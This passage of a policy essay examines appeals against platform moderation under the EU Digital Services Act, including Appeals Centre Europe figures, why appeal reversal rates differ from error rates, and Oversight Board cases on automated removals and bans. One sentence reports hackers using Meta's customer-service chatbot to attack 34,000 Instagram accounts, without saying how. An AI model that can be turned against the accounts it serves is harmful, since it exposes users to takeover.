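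The Commission told netzpolitik.org, a German news site, that closing this part of the case doesn't mean it found Meta compliant. *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the Commission has no other open proceedings about Meta's moderation or complaints process. Martha Dimitratou, who runs the campaign group Repro Uncensored, wants Meta to say who will examine the new evidence and how much of that work it will automate. She also wants deadlines for restoring accounts. These are the right demands, since a text box doesn't help people if nobody reads what they write in it.

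Enforcing rules on scam advertisements may lead to more wrongful suspensions. On December 3, the European Commission accused Meta of doing too little about these advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). If the Commission confirms this view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Meta could respond by acting on weaker signs of fraud, which would stop more scammers but probably also suspend more businesses like the Hansons'. But the Commission also suggested better training for the people who review scam advertisements.

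### Dispute bodies that can't see the post

If the platform rejects the complaint from the woman in Vienna, Article 21 lets her go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. She pays little or nothing. The platform must cooperate in good faith, but it doesn't have to follow the body's decision.

Hughes (2026), in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, calls this right revolutionary. He heads one of the dispute bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, whose figures are less encouraging. In the year to March 2026 it made about 10,300 decisions, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). In 7,378 of them, or 72%, the platform hadn't supplied the content, so the centre decided for the user by default without examining the case. It examined the rest:

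| Type of dispute | Decisions after examining the content | Share that went against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Post removed | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Post left up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Account suspended | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All types | 2,907 | 59% |

The process can work. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed an artistic nude, although the picture was blurred as Meta's rules require. The centre agreed, and Meta restored the photograph in March.

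Suspended users do much worse. More than 5,000 of their disputes fell within the centre's scope, but it was able to examine fewer than 150. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the post that had led to the suspension. The centre also doesn't accept disputes about child sexual abuse material or hacked accounts, so the people Meta wrongly accused in 2025 could not have used it.

YouTube argued in 2025 that it was holding back because the Appeals Centre lacked the privacy safeguards to receive users' data (The Sun Malaysia, *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*, 2025), though it has since sent its first cases. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, also find that platforms' participation and information sharing limit what dispute bodies can achieve. Some of these researchers work for another dispute body, User Rights,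 so they have an interest in the outcome, but the Appeals Centre's numbers support their finding.

A default decision should have more force. If, after say 30 days, a platform still can't produce the post that supposedly justified a suspension, it should have to restore the account. This rule would need an exception for material the platform can't legally share. In those cases, a regulator or the police could confirm that the material exists.

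### Why a 40% reversal rate isn't an error rate

Articles 15 and 42 of the DSA require platforms to publish reports on their moderation, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated systems. The largest platforms must break the accuracy figures down by language. The articles don't specify how to calculate an error rate, and the most readily available figures are about appeals.

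Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, users appeal 500 of the removals, and the platform reverses 200. It can report that it reversed 40% of appeals or 2% of removals. Neither figure is the error rate, though a critic will quote the first and the platform will prefer the second.

The 40% success rate covers only the 500 people who appealed, and they are more likely than others to have a good case. The 200 successful appeals are 2% of all 10,000 removals, but that is the true rate of wrongful removal only if all 9,500 people who didn't appeal deserved to lose their posts. Some surely did, but others may have missed the notice, not understood it or expected a machine to reject them. Even if the platform decided every appeal correctly, the number of wrongful removals could be anywhere from 200 to 9,700, or from 2% to 97%.

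The appeal figures also depend on how easy appealing is. If the platform hides the appeal link so that only 100 people find it, and the platform then reverses 60 of their removals, the second figure falls from 2% to 0.6%. The platform would seem to have cut its mistakes by 70%, even though its classifier hasn't changed. For the same reason, Meta's reversals may rise after it adds the text box, which would be a good sign.

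A platform can estimate how many wrongful removals appeals miss by reviewing a random sample of all removals. Suppose it picks 400 of its 10,000 removals at random and has experienced reviewers read them in context, without knowing who appealed. They find that 48, or 12%, were wrong. With a sample of this size, the true rate is probably between 9% and 15%. This implies about 1,200 wrongful removals, of which appeals corrected only about one in six.

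The platform would need more than one sample. If 100 of the removals also led to suspensions for child exploitation, only about four of them would appear among the 400 sampled, so the platform should sample such cases separately. It would also have to sample posts it left up to find violations it missed. Because its own reviewers may share its blind spots, an outside auditor should read some of the same posts. Meta already estimates its precision from samples, so the method is practical at large scale.

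The EU-wide figures have the same limits. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaints systems, and that platforms reversed about 30% of them. Those nearly 50 million reversals are a strong argument for having appeals, but they don't show how many of the platforms' other decisions were wrong. The Appeals Centre's 59% is even harder to interpret, because users choose which disputes to bring and platforms, in effect, choose which ones the Centre can examine.

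### What the Oversight Board has found

Meta also set up and funds an Oversight Board to review its moderation. The Board's decisions about particular posts bind Meta, as the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* explains, but its wider recommendations don't.

One of the first cases before Meta's Oversight Board, in January 2021, concerned a breast cancer awareness post from Brazil that Instagram's software had removed as nudity. The Board asked Meta to tell users when it used automation, let them appeal to a person, and regularly check a representative sample of automated removals for mistakes. These recommendations come close to what Articles 17, 20 and 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act now require or encourage.

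Software that works as intended can still spread a human error. In a case the Oversight Board decided in September 2022, a Meta reviewer had wrongly added a cartoon of police violence in Colombia to a bank of forbidden images, and the software then removed every copy it found. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98% won. Each successful appeal restored only one post, and the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Board took up the case. Once enough appeals against a removal succeed, a platform should therefore have to investigate the rule, image or threshold behind it.

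The Oversight Board decided its first case about a permanent ban on June 4, 2026. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), it found that Meta was right to disable an Instagram account that had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. But Meta acted only after she complained to employees she knew, so a victim without contacts at the company would have had no recourse.

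The case drew more than 750 public comments, mostly from people who believed Meta had banned them wrongly or didn't understand why they were banned. Many thought nobody had read their appeals. The Board can't hear users' appeals against bans, but it found that Meta's rules on suspensions contradict each other, with one page listing a 30-day restriction after five violations and another after ten. Instagram has almost nothing between a warning and a permanent ban, because its main intermediate penalty is a block on live broadcasting, which many people never use.

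The Board wants platforms to disclose what part automation played in a ban, let users explain their appeals in writing, and prioritize human review in borderline cases. But it treated the case as a pilot and offered these only as principles, not formal recommendations.

### What speed and scale can excuse

Platforms have good reasons to automate. Meta reports that in early tests its newer AI caught twice as much sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. The AI works in languages spoken by 98% of people online, and it can take over some repetitive reviews of graphic material that harm moderators. Meta's spokesman told The New York Times that the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes overall than human staff and catch 10% more violations.

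These figures are relative, so they don't show how many mistakes remain. If people would have made 100 mistakes, the AI makes 87, and those 87 users still need an appeal. If Meta uses the AI to take 20% more actions at the lower error rate, the total rises to about 104. Automated support also carries risks. Constantin reports that in May 2026 hackers used Meta's customer service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts.

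Software can justifiably remove a video of a massacre before anyone reviews it because speed matters, and platforms have too many posts to review each one in advance. Neither reason justifies skipping human review afterwards, because far fewer decisions reach that stage. At five minutes each, the 165 million complaints in the EU would have taken 13.75 million hours to review. That would have required about 3,800 full-time reviewers for two years, with the cost shared among all the platforms.

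An appeal can also give a reviewer context that even an accurate AI lacked. The case for sparing moderators is stronger when the images are horrific. A platform can blur the images and limit reviewers' shifts, but it should still have a person respond to anyone it has accused of child abuse.

Automation doesn't weaken the duty to give reasons. Software can record the rule, the score and the version of the classifier more reliably than a tired moderator. Even a platform that keeps some signals secret can tell users which post it acted on and which rule it applied.

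The need for speed does not justify deleting an account, because suspending it already protects other users. Meta warned Hanson, "All your information will be permanently deleted," but deletion adds no protection and can destroy the evidence for an appeal. A platform should keep a suspended account hidden but intact until the six-month complaint period has ended and any dispute is over.
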